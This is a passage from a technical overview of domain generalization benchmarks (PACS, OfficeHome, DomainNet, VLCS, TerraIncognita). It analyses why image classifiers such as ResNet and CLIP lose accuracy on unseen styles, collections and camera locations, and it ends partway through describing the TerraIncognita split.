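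Somavarapu and colleagues looked more closely at sketches. A ResNet-18 trained without any alteration of the images classified 65.7% of them correctly. Random crops, flips and colour changes raised this to 71.9%, and adding painting styles raised it to 78.9%. On cue-conflict images that they made from PACS sketches, the share of shape answers rose in step, from 5% to 9% to 29%. Yet the texture information was still there. A new linear classifier trained on the network's features could identify the texture's class 99% of the time, almost as often as before. Somavarapu and colleagues suggest that the last layer may have learned to ignore texture that the features still contain. (The test set was small, with at most 45 images per class.)

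They also varied which domains supplied the styles. With sketches as the target, cartoon styles alone gave 79.6% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for photographic styles alone and 74.5% for painting styles from PACS. With paintings as the target, photographic styles were the useful ones. Restyling seems to work best when it happens to make images resemble the target. Restyling every image instead of a quarter of them cut accuracy on cartoons from 77.6% to 72.1%.

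The gains from MixStyle and the stylised images, at least, were measured with a ResNet-18. In 2020, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training already scored two points higher than MixStyle did with the smaller network.

### Why so large a change costs so few points

A sketch of a giraffe looks very different from a photograph of one, but it looks even less like a guitar. The change in style lowers accuracy only when it causes a model to misclassify the image, and the seven PACS classes are distinct enough that an image can change a lot and still be classified correctly. Four of the classes are four-legged animals, but even these differ in the neck, trunk or general build, so a crude outline is usually enough to identify the class.

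The classifier head makes this precise. It gives class $k$ the score $w_k\cdot\phi(x)+b_k$, where $\phi(x)$ is the image's feature vector. Suppose the correct class $y$ beats class $k$ by a margin $m$, and that drawing the object instead of photographing it shifts the vector by $\delta$. The head then prefers $k$ only if

$$(w_k - w_y)\cdot\delta > m.$$

A long shift $\delta$ does no damage if it points in a direction that does not separate the classes, or if the margin is large. Adding similar classes tends to shrink the smallest margin, because some rival is then always close. (This is also why the visual or measured size of a shift need not match the accuracy lost.)

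Wang and colleagues' results for zero-shot CLIP fit this account. CLIP classified 88.1% of sketches correctly in PACS and 63.2% in DomainNet, which has 345 classes. Its accuracy was 11.8 percentage points lower on sketches than on photographs in PACS, and 20.2 points lower in DomainNet. The two sets of sketches come from different sources, so the number of classes may not be the only reason for the difference.

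A model still needs suitable features even when the classes are easy. With the same seven classes, AlexNet misclassified nearly half of the sketches.

### What PACS can still measure

With CLIP ViT-B/16, most recent methods score close to 97% on PACS, and Wang and colleagues reached 98.7% with the larger ViT-L/14. *RADAR* (2026) finds that the four domains still separate partially in the first layer of CLIP, but these differences in style evidently no longer prevent correct classification.

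Most of the remaining mistakes are on sketches. Judging by its accuracies, zero-shot CLIP makes about 2 mistakes on photographs, 21 on cartoons, 59 on paintings and 468 on sketches. Wang and colleagues' method, which trains CLIP to attend to the same regions of an image after random changes of colour and sharpness, reduces the sketch mistakes to about 350. On photographs and cartoons it scores 0.1 points lower than zero-shot CLIP, a difference of two images in each case. Differences of a few tenths of a point in the PACS average are therefore weak evidence that one method is better, and accuracy on sketches is more informative. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) says that the existing benchmarks have too few classes and images to evaluate models like CLIP properly.

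PACS is useful for detecting damage from fine-tuning because accuracy can still fall a long way, even though there is little room for improvement. Gan and Wei note that CoOp, which leaves CLIP's weights alone and tunes only the prompt that accompanies the class names, scores below zero-shot CLIP on PACS. In the results that Wang and colleagues collected, ERM fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 92.9%. That loss falls between the tiny loss with Gan and Wei's recipe and the much larger loss with Teterwak and colleagues' recipe. On PACS, the choice of fine-tuning recipe now affects accuracy far more than the choice among the leading methods.

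## OfficeHome and DomainNet, where there are many classes and some labels are wrong

OfficeHome and DomainNet vary the style of the images, as PACS does, but they have 65 and 345 classes instead of seven. Even a CLIP model trained on the target domain scored 86.2% on OfficeHome and 70.4% on DomainNet, against 97.2% on PACS. A good part of the difficulty is therefore distinguishing so many classes in any style. The number of classes does not explain everything, because ERM's accuracy in 2020 ranged from 13% to 61% across DomainNet's six domains, which all have the same classes.

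### Where the images come from

Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues (2017) introduced OfficeHome in *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* because they thought existing datasets were too small for deep networks. Its classes are everyday objects such as beds, hammers, mugs and printers. They took art and ordinary photographs from sites such as DeviantArt and Flickr, clipart from several clipart sites, and product pictures from Amazon. They then removed unsuitable images by hand. The art domain mixes sketches, paintings and ornaments. Product pictures show an object without a background, while the domain called "real" contains ordinary photographs. Two of the four domains are therefore mostly photographic, so at least one is always among the sources.

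The main problem in building OfficeHome was finding enough public-domain images. The version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used has about 60 images per class in each domain, compared with about 360 in PACS. The smallest class in the art domain has only 15 images, which leaves 12 for training after a fifth are set aside for validation.

Peng, Huang and colleagues built DomainNet to be larger and harder than older datasets, because methods already scored 90% or more on several of them (*Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, 2018). For five of the six domains, they searched image search engines for a class name and a domain name together ("aeroplane painting", for example) and downloaded 1.2 million results. Many of these did not fit, so twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours filtering them. Two people checked each image, and it stayed only if both agreed on it. About 423,500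 images (35%) remained, with roughly 150 per class in clipart and infograph, 220 in painting and sketch, and 510 in real.

The sixth domain, quickdraw, comes from *Quick, Draw!*, an online game in which players have a few seconds to draw a given word. The game stores each drawing as a series of points. Peng and colleagues joined the points with smooth curves and took 500 drawings for each class.

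### How more classes lower accuracy

A classifier gets an image right only if the correct class outscores every other class. As a simplification, suppose that each wrong class has the same small chance $p$ of outscoring the correct one, independently of the others. With $K$ classes, the accuracy is then

$$(1-p)^{K-1}.$$

The table shows what happens when $p$ is 0.2%, and what happens if a change of style doubles it.

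| | 7 classes | 65 classes | 345 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ = 0.2% | 98.8 | 88.0 | 50.2 |
| $p$ = 0.4% | 97.6 | 77.4 | 25.2 |
| Accuracy lost | 1.2 | 10.6 | 25.0 |

In this model, extra classes lower accuracy even without a change of domain, and they also make the same change of domain lower accuracy by more. Some of DomainNet's transfer loss may therefore be due to its number of classes, so the split between transfer loss and remainder does not cleanly separate the effect of style from the effect of class count.

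Real classifiers depart somewhat from this model. Their mistakes cluster among a few similar classes, and a network is unlikely to mistake a lobster for a bus. The model also predicts a much larger transfer loss on OfficeHome than on PACS, but Teterwak and colleagues measured similar losses for ERM, 11.2 points on OfficeHome and 12.0 on PACS. One likely reason is that OfficeHome's domains differ less in style, and its sources always include photographs. Another is that the effect of adding classes depends on which classes are added, not just how many.

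OfficeHome has separate classes for pens, pencils and markers, for desk lamps and lamp shades, and for computers, laptops and monitors. A rough outline is usually enough to tell a giraffe from a guitar in PACS, but telling a pencil from a marker depends on the tip or the cap, which a drawing may leave out.

Some of DomainNet's classes overlap in meaning. It has classes for "bird", "owl", "parrot" and "flamingo", for "beard" and "goatee", and for "face", "nose" and "mouth". A picture of an owl is also a picture of a bird, but only one of these labels counts as correct. The network has to learn which label the dataset uses, and better features for recognising owls will not help with that.

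An image can also contain objects from two classes. Teterwak and colleagues compared images that CLIP matched well with their class name and images that it matched less well. They described the differences with VisDiff, a system in which a language model proposes what distinguishes two sets of images. Among OfficeHome's product pictures of keyboards, the weaker matches tended to include a gaming mouse. Among DomainNet's clipart of cats, the weaker matches tended to show dogs as well. Both "mouse" and "dog" are classes in their respective datasets, so a network can name an object that is in the picture and still be marked wrong.

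### Comparisons between different numbers of classes

In their 2020 study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used the same network and training procedure on PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, so their ERM scores are roughly comparable across the three datasets. The table groups these scores by the kind of image in the target domain.

| Target domain | PACS (7 classes) | OfficeHome (65) | DomainNet (345) |
|---|---|---|---|
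| Photographs ("photo" or "real") | 97.8 | 77.3 | 60.6 |
| Art or painting | 88.1 | 62.7 | 46.3 |
| Cartoon or clipart | 77.9 | 53.4 | 58.4 |
| Sketch | 79.1 | – | 49.7 |

When the unseen domain is photographs, accuracy is about 20 points lower on OfficeHome than on PACS, and another 17 points lower on DomainNet. Style can hardly explain these drops, since the test images are photographs in all three cases and the network was pretrained on photographs. Accuracy on art falls similarly.

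Clipart is an exception. ERM scored five points higher on DomainNet's clipart than on OfficeHome's, even though DomainNet has more than five times as many classes. A plausible reason is that DomainNet has more training data, with about 1,600 source images per class when clipart is the target, compared with about 180 for OfficeHome. DomainNet's sources also include sketches and doodles, which may prepare a model for clipart better than product photographs do. And many of OfficeHome's objects, such as printers, ovens and file cabinets, are roughly box-shaped and hard to tell apart once an artist has simplified them. These scores aren't enough to separate the three explanations, but they do show that accuracy doesn't depend on the number of classes alone.

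Peng and colleagues came closer to a controlled experiment. They kept paintings as the source and photographs as the target, and raised the number of classes in steps from 20 to 345. They were testing methods for domain adaptation, which also train on unlabelled target images. All the methods did well with few classes and worse as the number grew, but they declined at different rates. One method, called Self-Ensembling, was the best with few classes and the worst with more than 150. The ranking of methods on a dataset like PACS may therefore say little about their ranking on DomainNet. (The number of classes was not quite the only thing that changed, because each added class also brought its own training images and could be easier or harder than the ones before.)

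Venkateswara and colleagues found weaker evidence of the same effect. They compared their own method with DANN, which trains the feature extractor until a second network can no longer distinguish the domains. DANN was more accurate on Office, an older dataset with 31 classes (75.2% against 73.0%), but slightly less accurate on OfficeHome (44.9% against 45.5%). They suggest that DANN aligns whole domains without regard to class, so its features may separate classes less well when there are many of them. The differences are small, and the two datasets also differ in style, so this is weak evidence at best.

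Researchers also use smaller versions of DomainNet, but these change more than the number of classes. The common 126-class subset and mini-DomainNet, which has the same number of classes, both keep only four domains (clipart, painting, real and sketch). They leave out quickdraw and infograph, on which accuracy is lowest. Mini-DomainNet also shrinks the images. In the 2020 scores, ERM's average accuracy rises from 41.2% to 53.8% when only the four remaining domains are counted, with all 345 classes still in place. A higher score on a reduced version is therefore poor evidence about the effect of the number of classes, unless the comparison uses the same four domains on both sides. Even then, the sources would differ, because training on the full dataset also includes quickdraw and infograph images.

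### OfficeHome by target domain

Clipart has the lowest accuracy in OfficeHome for both the 2020 ResNet-50 and Teterwak and colleagues' OpenCLIP models. The second row of the table comes from Venkateswara and colleagues, who trained and tested within one domain at a time. They extracted feature vectors from the images with an older network, VGG-F, and trained only a linear classifier on those vectors.

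| | Art | Clipart | Product | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ERM, target unseen | 62.7 | 53.4 | 76.5 | 77.3 |
| VGG-F features, trained on the target domain | 45.0 | 54.0 | 66.4 | 59.7 |
| OpenCLIP, zero-shot | 83.4 | 73.2 | 92.4 | 92.6 |
| OpenCLIP, ERM, target unseen | 69.2 | 63.9 | 83.9 | 83.1 |

VGG-F is too weak to serve as a reference for ResNet-50, and subtracting the first row from the second would give negative losses on three domains. Without any target images, the ResNet-50 beat the VGG-F classifier by 10 to 18 points on art, product and real, but was half a point behind on clipart. Unless clipart suits VGG-F unusually well, this still suggests that the lack of target images lowers accuracy more on clipart than on the other three domains.

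The VGG-F classifier did worst on Art even though it had trained on that domain, possibly because Art mixes several media or because some of its classes are very small. The ResNet-50 scores highest on Product and Real, as expected. When one of them is the target, the other is among the sources, and the model had already trained on many photographs from ImageNet.

Fine-tuning OpenCLIP by ERM lowered its accuracy on all four domains, by 14 points on art and by 8 to 10 points on the others.

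### DomainNet's doodles and infographics

DomainNet's two lowest scores, on quickdraw and infograph, have nearly opposite causes. For each domain, Peng and colleagues trained a network on 70% of the images and tested it on the remaining 30%. The table gives evidence for the difference by comparing their target-trained accuracies for ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, with the 2020 scores for ERM.

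| | ERM, target unseen (ResNet-50) | Trained on the target domain (ResNet-101) | Difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 58.4 | 69.3 | 10.9 | 30.7 |
| Infograph | 19.2 | 34.5 | 15.3 | 65.5 |
| Painting | 46.3 | 66.3 | 20.0 | 33.7 |
| Quickdraw | 12.8 | 66.8 | 54.0 | 33.2 |
| Real | 60.6 | 80.1 | 19.5 | 19.9 |
| Sketch | 49.7 | 60.7 | 11.0 | 39.3 |
| Mean | 41.2 | 63.0 | 21.8 | 37.0 |

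The difference only approximates the transfer loss. ResNet-101 is the larger network, which exaggerates the loss, but it trained on only one domain, without the other five, which understates it. Neither problem is likely to change the result for quickdraw. Peng and colleagues' baseline, trained on the other five domains, classified 13.3% of the doodles correctly, almost the same as in the 2020 study.

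A network trained on doodles classifies two thirds of them correctly, about the same share as for paintings. Even a weak network such as AlexNet reached 68.0%. Training on other kinds of image therefore prepares a network very poorly for doodles, even though they are not especially hard to recognise. The loss of 54 points is about as large as that of Teterwak and colleagues' ERM model on TerraIncognita.

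DomainNet's sketches and doodles are both drawings, but most of the sketches come from websites and often have shading and careful proportions, while a doodle is a few thin lines drawn under a time limit. An AlexNet trained only on sketches classified 11.8% of the doodles correctly, which was the best result from any single source. Training on photographs gave 4.9% and training on paintings 2.6%. An AlexNet trained only on doodles also did poorly on the other five domains, averaging 5.9%.

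Training on unlabelled doodles does not necessarily help. Peng and colleagues' own method uses unlabelled target images to bring the averages and other simple statistics of the features closer together across domains. Compared with ordinary training on the pooled sources, its best version raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points on each of the other five domains, but cut it from 13.3% to 6.3% on doodles.

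Infographics are hard to classify even for a network that has trained on them. ResNet-101 got 34.5% of them right and the deeper ResNet-152 got 36.1%. The low accuracy probably comes from what the images contain. An infographic about sheep may be mostly text, charts and icons, with one small sheep in a corner, and the network receives the whole page reduced to 224 by 224 pixels. A shortage of examples does not explain the result, because clipart has about the same number of images per class and ResNet-101 reached 69.3% there.

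Teterwak and colleagues give some support for this account. Across DomainNet and three of the other datasets, they found that CLIP tends to match an image less well with its class name when the object fills less of the picture. The VisDiff descriptions of poorly matched infographics mention the leather industry for "sheep", recipes for "banana" and player statistics for "hockey puck". Here the label names the infographic's topic, and the object may be tiny or absent.

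Another of Peng and colleagues' results supports this. Their AlexNet trained on infographics classified 27.7% of new infographics and 26.4% of photographs correctly, so it had evidently learned something about the objects. Pretraining probably also made the photographs easier to classify. An AlexNet trained on photographs classified only 10.2% of infographics correctly.

Peng and colleagues attribute the difficulty of DomainNet, and of these two domains in particular, mainly to the large number of classes. This may well explain why accuracy is low in general, but it cannot explain why accuracy is 46 points lower on quickdraw than on clipart, because both have the same 345 classes.

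CLIP changes the picture for infographics much more than for doodles. Teterwak and colleagues' results by domain were:

| | Clipart | Infograph | Painting | Quickdraw | Real | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, zero-shot | 74.9 | 49.6 | 68.7 | 12.7 | 85.7 | 66.0 |
| OpenCLIP, ERM | 73.1 | 27.4 | 55.7 | 19.0 | 68.5 | 59.3 |
| OpenCLIP, CLIPood | 78.4 | 52.9 | 72.6 | 21.2 | 85.9 | 70.7 |

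Without any training on DomainNet, OpenCLIP classified half of the infographics correctly, well above the 36.1% of a ResNet-152 trained on them. The 65.5-point remainder in the earlier table is therefore specific to networks like the ResNet. CLIP is good at reading text in images, and infographics often name their subject in large letters, so OpenCLIP may be using that text to classify them. This would also fit its accuracy falling to 27.4% after ERM fine-tuning, if fine-tuning weakened its ability to read. But these scores do not test that explanation, and broader pretraining alone could account for the zero-shot result.

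On Quickdraw's doodles, zero-shot OpenCLIP did no better than the 2020 ResNet-50. Quickdraw is the only one of the six domains where ERM fine-tuning beat zero-shot classification, but the best methods that Teterwak and colleagues tested still reached only 25.2% there.

Most or all of CLIPood's transfer loss on DomainNet is probably on quickdraw. Quickdraw alone would account for the whole loss if the target-trained CLIP model got 62% of the doodles right. That seems well within reach of CLIP, since AlexNet reached 68.0% after training on doodles, although the CLIP model had to learn all six domains at once. On the other five domains taken together, CLIPood therefore probably did about as well as a model trained on them, and its remaining errors came mostly from the difficulty of the task.

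### Wrong labels

DomainNet's annotators removed most of the bad search results but not all of them. Teterwak and colleagues looked for the rest with the help of CLIP. For every image, they computed the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and for the name of its labelled class. A low score means that, for CLIP, the picture and the label do not go together. They then drew 100 images at random from each range of low scores in each dataset and checked the labels by hand. The share of wrong labels was:

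| Similarity score | DomainNet | OfficeHome | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00–0.05 | 65% | 100% | – |
| 0.05–0.10 | 35% | 45% | 46% |
| 0.10–0.15 | 33% | 28% | 5% |
| 0.15–0.20 | 11% | 12% | 0% |

They considered labels scoring below 0.15 too unreliable and discarded every image in that range, which removed 7.64% of DomainNet, 3.05% of PACS and 0.92% of OfficeHome. In two of the three discarded ranges, about two thirds of the DomainNet images had correct labels, but CLIP had failed to match them to the class name, as it might with a crude doodle. The 7.64% is therefore not DomainNet's error rate.

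Probably a few per cent of DomainNet's images are mislabelled. Between 33% and 65% of the discarded images had wrong labels, depending on how they were spread over the three ranges, and these make up between 2.5% and 5% of the whole dataset. More errors remain above the cut-off. For example, if a fifth of all DomainNet images scored between 0.15 and 0.20, an error rate of 11% among them would add another 2.2%. In OfficeHome, the discarded images with wrong labels make up less than 1% of the dataset.

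Some of the errors seem to come from the way search engines treat words. According to VisDiff, poorly matched infographics in the class "trumpet" tend to show mushrooms, and some mushrooms are called trumpets. Poorly matched clipart of "tiger" tends to show airplanes. The class "mouse" may mix two meanings of the word, since the weaker matches feature a cable in the photographs and cute small animals in the clipart. VisDiff worked from at most 30 images per group, so these descriptions point to possible errors but don't measure how common they are.

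To see what wrong labels do to a score, take 1,000 test images of which 50 are mislabelled, which is 5%. A perfect classifier names the object in all 1,000 correctly, but its answer disagrees with the label on 50 of them, so its measured accuracy is 95%. More generally, if a share $e$ of the labels is wrong and a classifier is truly right on a share $a$ of the images, its measured accuracy is

$$(1-e)\,a + e\,m,$$

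where $m$ is the share of mislabelled images on which it happens to give the same wrong answer as the label. With 345 classes and random errors, $m$ is close to zero.

Suppose a model trained on the target domain correctly classifies 80% of the images, and a model that never saw that domain correctly classifies 60%. Their measured accuracies are 76% and 57%. The transfer loss shrinks slightly, from 20 points to 19, while the remainder, which is the target-trained model's error, grows from 20 points to 24. Random errors in the test labels therefore make a dataset look harder but have little effect on the measured transfer loss.

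Errors that follow a pattern can have the opposite effect. If many infographics labelled "trumpet" show mushrooms, a model trained on infographics can learn to predict "trumpet" for infographics of mushrooms. This raises $m$ and therefore the target-trained reference. A model trained on the other five domains is unlikely to learn the same mistake, so its correct prediction, "mushroom", counts as an error and adds to the transfer loss.

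Wrong labels explain only a small part of DomainNet's difficulty. If they capped accuracy at 95%, they would account for at most 5 of the 29.6 points of error that remained after Teterwak and colleagues trained their CLIP model on the target domain. They also tested that model on images that CLIP had matched well with their class names (scores of 0.21 to 0.40). Wrong labels should be rarest there, since they become less common as the score rises. The model's accuracy on these images was 97.8% in PACS, 88.5% in OfficeHome and 81.6% in DomainNet. Most of the remaining DomainNet errors in this group probably come from similar or overlapping classes, and from pictures that contain more than one class.

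## VLCS and the differences between four photo collections

VLCS contains only photographs, in just five classes (bird, car, chair, dog and person), so neither drawing style nor a long list of similar classes can explain models' errors on it. ERM scored only 77.4% on VLCS in 2020, eight points below its score on PACS. The low score is more surprising because the VLCS domains look fairly alike. *Bringing Equity to Classification* (2023) describes them as less distinguishable than those of PACS.

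*Unbiased Metric Learning* (Fang, Xu and Rockmore, 2013) introduced VLCS, which combines images from four older collections. Most Caltech101 images show one object in the center. The makers of LabelMe wanted complex scenes with many objects, and SUN09 also consists of whole scenes. PASCAL VOC 2007 often shows objects from unusual angles.

The classes are also distributed very differently:

| | Bird | Car | Chair | Dog | Person | Total |
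|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 237 | 123 | 118 | 67 | 870 | 1,415 |
| VOC2007 | 330 | 699 | 428 | 420 | 1,499 | 3,376 |
| SUN09 | 21 | 933 | 1,036 | 31 | 1,261 | 3,282 |
| LabelMe | 80 | 1,209 | 89 | 43 | 1,235 | 2,656 |

The row totals match those in *Domain Generalization under Conditional and Label Shifts via Variational Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021). A classifier that always predicted "person" would score 61% on Caltech101, 44% on VOC2007, 38% on SUN09 and 46% on LabelMe. Cars and people make up 92% of LabelMe. VOC2007 has about as many dogs as chairs, while SUN09 has 33 chairs for every dog.

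The Caltech101 images are also less varied than the class names suggest. Their counts match the sizes of the original Caltech101 categories, so it appears that the 870 person images are two sets of 435 face pictures, the 67 dog images all show dalmatians, and the 123 car images all show cars from the side.

### Telling the collections apart

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple linear classifier to identify which of twelve well-known collections, including the four in VLCS, an image came from. They used 1,000 training images from each collection. The classifier was right for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. It tended to confuse scene collections with each other and single-object collections with each other.

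Different subject matter could explain much of this, since some collections have more city streets and others more countryside. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test with cropped pictures of cars from ImageNet and the four VLCS collections. The classifier still identified the right collection 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech101 had a strong bias toward side views, and ImageNet had many racing cars. SUN09 and LabelMe cars looked similar, except that small objects often blocked the view of the LabelMe cars.

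Newer collections are far larger and were intended to be more varied, but improved networks can still tell them apart. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a modern convolutional network to identify which of three web-scale collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp) an image came from, using a million images from each. The network was correct for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With six collections, its accuracy was 69.2%. Twenty machine learning researchers averaged 45.4% on the three-collection task, even though they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked.

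The network still reached 68.4% when Liu and He shrank all the images to 32 by 32 pixels, so it was not simply detecting traces of file compression. A network trained to tell apart three random parts of a single collection did no better than chance on new images, so the original network was not just memorising pictures either. The features a network learned from identifying which collection an image came from also helped it recognise objects. A linear classifier on these features reached 27.7% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, compared with 6.7% on the features of an untrained network. The differences between the collections therefore seem to include what the pictures show, although Liu and He say the concrete form of these differences remains largely unclear.

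As with the drawing styles in PACS, a network may detect these differences and still classify the images correctly.

### Training on one collection and testing on another

Torralba and Efros also measured how well a car classifier from one collection worked on others. They trained each classifier on 500 images with a car and 2,000 without, then tested it on 50 with and 1,000 without. Their measure was average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks the images with cars above the rest. A random ranking would score about 5%. The results for the VLCS collections were:

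| Trained on | Tested on Caltech101 | VOC2007 | SUN09 | LabelMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 96.9 | 19.5 | 7.5 | 31.1 |
| VOC2007 | 44.2 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 25.5 |
| SUN09 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 28.2 | 29.5 |
| LabelMe | 43.6 | 16.7 | 14.7 | 34.0 |

The classifier trained on Caltech101 was nearly perfect on that collection and close to random on SUN09. The choice of training collection mattered much less on LabelMe. Even the classifier trained on LabelMe reached only 34.0% there, so most of the difficulty did not come from the change of collection. Across all six collections in the experiment, average precision fell from 53.4% on the collection a classifier was trained on to 27.5% on the others.

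Training examples from other collections were a poor substitute for examples from the collection used for testing. In a related test on locating cars in images, Torralba and Efros estimated that, for a detector tested on VOC2007, one LabelMe example was worth 0.26 of a VOC2007 example and a Caltech101 example was worth nothing.

Several causes may explain the differences between photo collections. Collectors select different kinds of images, and photographers have habits, such as putting the object in the centre. Annotators also define categories differently. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) notes that similar images may get different names, and the same name may cover images that look quite different. Finally, collections differ in which images they use as examples of "not a car". This should matter little in VLCS, where every image belongs to one of the five classes.

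Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012) proposed an early remedy in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*. They trained a classifier with one set of weights shared by all collections and a separate set for each collection's bias.

The 2011 classifiers used hand-designed features and no pretraining, so the size of these losses says little about a modern network.

### Accuracy by target collection

The table below shows accuracy on each VLCS collection when it is the target. The ResNet-18 scores come from *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (Jiang and Veitch, 2022), the ResNet-50 scores from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, and the CLIP scores from Wang and colleagues. The last row gives the range of accuracy across six methods that train CLIP, or a small addition to it, on the other three collections.

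| | Caltech101 | VOC2007 | SUN09 | LabelMe | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ERM (2022) | 95.3 | 72.7 | 69.9 | 64.6 | 75.6 |
| ResNet-50, ERM (2020) | 97.6 | 76.4 | 72.2 | 63.3 | 77.4 |
| CLIP, zero-shot (2025) | 99.8 | 85.7 | 75.5 | 69.1 | 82.5 |
| CLIP, six trained methods (2025) | 98.3–99.9 | 84.4–87.3 | 77.8–81.5 | 61.5–68.8 | 80.9–83.8 |

Caltech101 raises the average a good deal. Without it, the ResNet-50 would have scored 70.6%.

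The collections rank in the same order in every row. Zero-shot CLIP was never trained on the other three collections, so training on them cannot explain its low score on LabelMe. This suggests that much of the difference in scores between the collections comes from the target images and their labels.

Two other results support this. Teterwak and colleagues' reference model, trained on all four collections, averaged 87.9% on VLCS. Its Caltech101 accuracy can't have exceeded 100%, so it averaged at least 83.9% on the other three, and probably close to that. The same OpenCLIP network averaged 82.4% zero-shot, or about 76.5% on the other three if it was nearly perfect on Caltech101, as OpenAI's CLIP was. Training on the target therefore reduced Caltech101's lead from about 23 points to 16, roughly two thirds of its original size.

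A larger image encoder does little to improve CLIP's accuracy on VLCS. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, going from the smallest CLIP model (ViT-B/32) to the largest (ViT-L/14) raised zero-shot accuracy from 78.9% to 86.6% on OfficeHome and from 94.9% to 98.3% on PACS, but only from 80.9% to 81.9% on VLCS. The model in between scored 82.5% on VLCS.

But the source collections do matter. All six trained methods beat zero-shot CLIP on SUN09, by 2 to 6 points, but did worse than it on LabelMe, by up to 7.6 points. Training on the other collections therefore widened the gap between SUN09 and LabelMe from 6.4 points to between 10 and 16. The sources matter more when the features are weaker. Liu and colleagues' method, which used features from an AlexNet-type network, lost between 4 and 15 points when they removed one of the three source collections, though part of that loss may come from having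 fewer training images. Two of the older methods in their comparison also scored slightly higher on LabelMe than on SUN09, so the order of the bottom two collections can vary.

The shared order does not prove that Caltech101 is easy for every classifier. ImageNet and CLIP's training data both come largely from the web, where pictures with one clear object are common, so Caltech101 may be easy only for networks trained on such data.

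Class frequencies explain some of the losses. Liu and colleagues correct for them by multiplying the probability of each class by

$$\frac{\text{share of the class in this domain}}{\text{share of the class in the pooled training data}}.$$

If an unclear SUN09 image could show either a chair or a dog, this correction favours "chair". The full method averaged 76.9% accuracy on VLCS, compared with 73.7% without the correction. The gains were largest on SUN09 (4.8 points) and LabelMe (3.6 points).

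Class frequencies alone do not explain why training on the other collections helps on SUN09 and hurts on LabelMe, because the mismatch between sources and target is about equally large in both cases. For either target, about a quarter of the pooled source images would need a different class to match the target's class mix. SUN09 has more chairs than its sources, and LabelMe has more cars.

### Crowded scenes with a single label

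Like some images in OfficeHome and DomainNet, a VLCS photograph can contain objects from two classes but has only one label. If a street scene shows a parked car and two pedestrians, the picture alone doesn't determine whether the label is "car" or "person". A classifier trained on that collection may learn how its images were labelled, for example by the larger object, but one trained on other collections may learn a rule that doesn't fit. LabelMe seems especially prone to this problem, since nearly all its images are labelled "car" or "person", and cars and people often appear together.

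Teterwak and colleagues' check for wrong labels gives some evidence of this. Their filter, which removed images that CLIP matched poorly with their class names, discarded 12.41% of VLCS, the largest share of any of the five datasets. Yet most of the discarded images were labelled correctly. In the hand-checked samples, 33% of labels were wrong in the lowest range of match scores, 14% in the next and 9% in the highest discarded range. The discarded images with wrong labels therefore make up between 1% and 4% of VLCS, depending on how the discarded images were spread over these ranges. Just above the cut-off, 3% of labels were wrong. VLCS probably does not have the most wrong labels of the five datasets.

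The discarded images were hard even for the model trained on all four collections. Its accuracy was 93.8% on the well-matched images and 92.4% on the weaker matches that survived the filter, but only 87.9% on the whole dataset. It must therefore have classified only about half of the discarded images correctly, though this figure is rough because the averages weight the four collections equally. Wrong labels are too rare to account for all of these errors. Many of the images probably do contain the labelled object, but it is small or less prominent than an object from another of the five classes.

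Training on the target also helped mainly where the match was weak. Zero-shot OpenCLIP scored 95.9% on the well-matched images, two points above the target-trained model, but 80.2% on the weaker matches, 12 points below it. Training on a collection may mostly have taught the model how that collection labels unclear pictures, which would explain this pattern, but the model could also have learned the class frequencies or become better at finding small objects. The comparison somewhat favours zero-shot classification on the well-matched images, because the same network's match scores defined the groups.

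Teterwak and colleagues found that small objects in VLCS, as in DomainNet, tend to match their class names poorly, and VisDiff's descriptions of the weaker matches fit this. For SUN09 cars, the descriptions mention historical architecture, which suggests that the car takes up little of the picture. For LabelMe, they mention people walking on city streets for "chair", gatherings of people for "dog", and people near water for "bird". A model that answered "person" for these LabelMe images would often be naming something in the picture.

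These results don't show how many VLCS photographs contain two or more of the five classes. Annotators could find out by marking every class present in each image. Counting any marked class as correct would then show how much of the error comes from giving each image only one label.

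## TerraIncognita and camera locations not seen in training

TerraIncognita consists of photographs, like VLCS, but they come from camera traps. Biologists fix each camera to one spot in the wild, and the heat or movement of a passing animal triggers it. Nobody chooses the moment, angle or subject of each photograph, so the domains don't differ in photographers' habits, which help distinguish the VLCS collections. All four cameras are in the American Southwest, and their domains share the same ten classes. Yet ERM had a transfer loss of 53 points on TerraIncognita, far more than on any other dataset.

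The images come from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which set out to measure how well classifiers work at locations not seen in training. People tend to take sharp, well-lit pictures with the subject in the centre, but a camera trap records whatever passes. The paper lists six difficulties: poor light, motion blur, small or distant animals, bushes or rocks in the way, camouflage, and animals so close that only part of the body is in view. At night some cameras use infrared light and others a white flash, so a bobcat can look quite different at two locations.

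A fixed camera also captures the same rocks and bushes in thousands of images. Suppose that 70% of the animals at one camera are raccoons. If the animal is a grey blur in a corner, the background is the clearest thing in the picture, and a network can lower its training error by recognising the place and predicting "raccoon". This works on further images from the same camera. At a new camera the rocks are different, and a bush may resemble one that the network learned to associate with coyotes.

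### The 2018 experiment

Beery and colleagues picked 20 camera locations at random from a collection of 140. These supplied 57,868 images in 15 animal classes, plus a class for empty frames. Empty frames occur when wind or rising heat triggers the camera, or when the animal leaves too soon. Each trigger produces a sequence of one to five frames, about a second apart.

They divided the images as follows:

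1. Nine random locations supplied the test images for new locations, and a tenth supplied validation images.
2. At the other ten locations, images from odd days became the test set for known locations.
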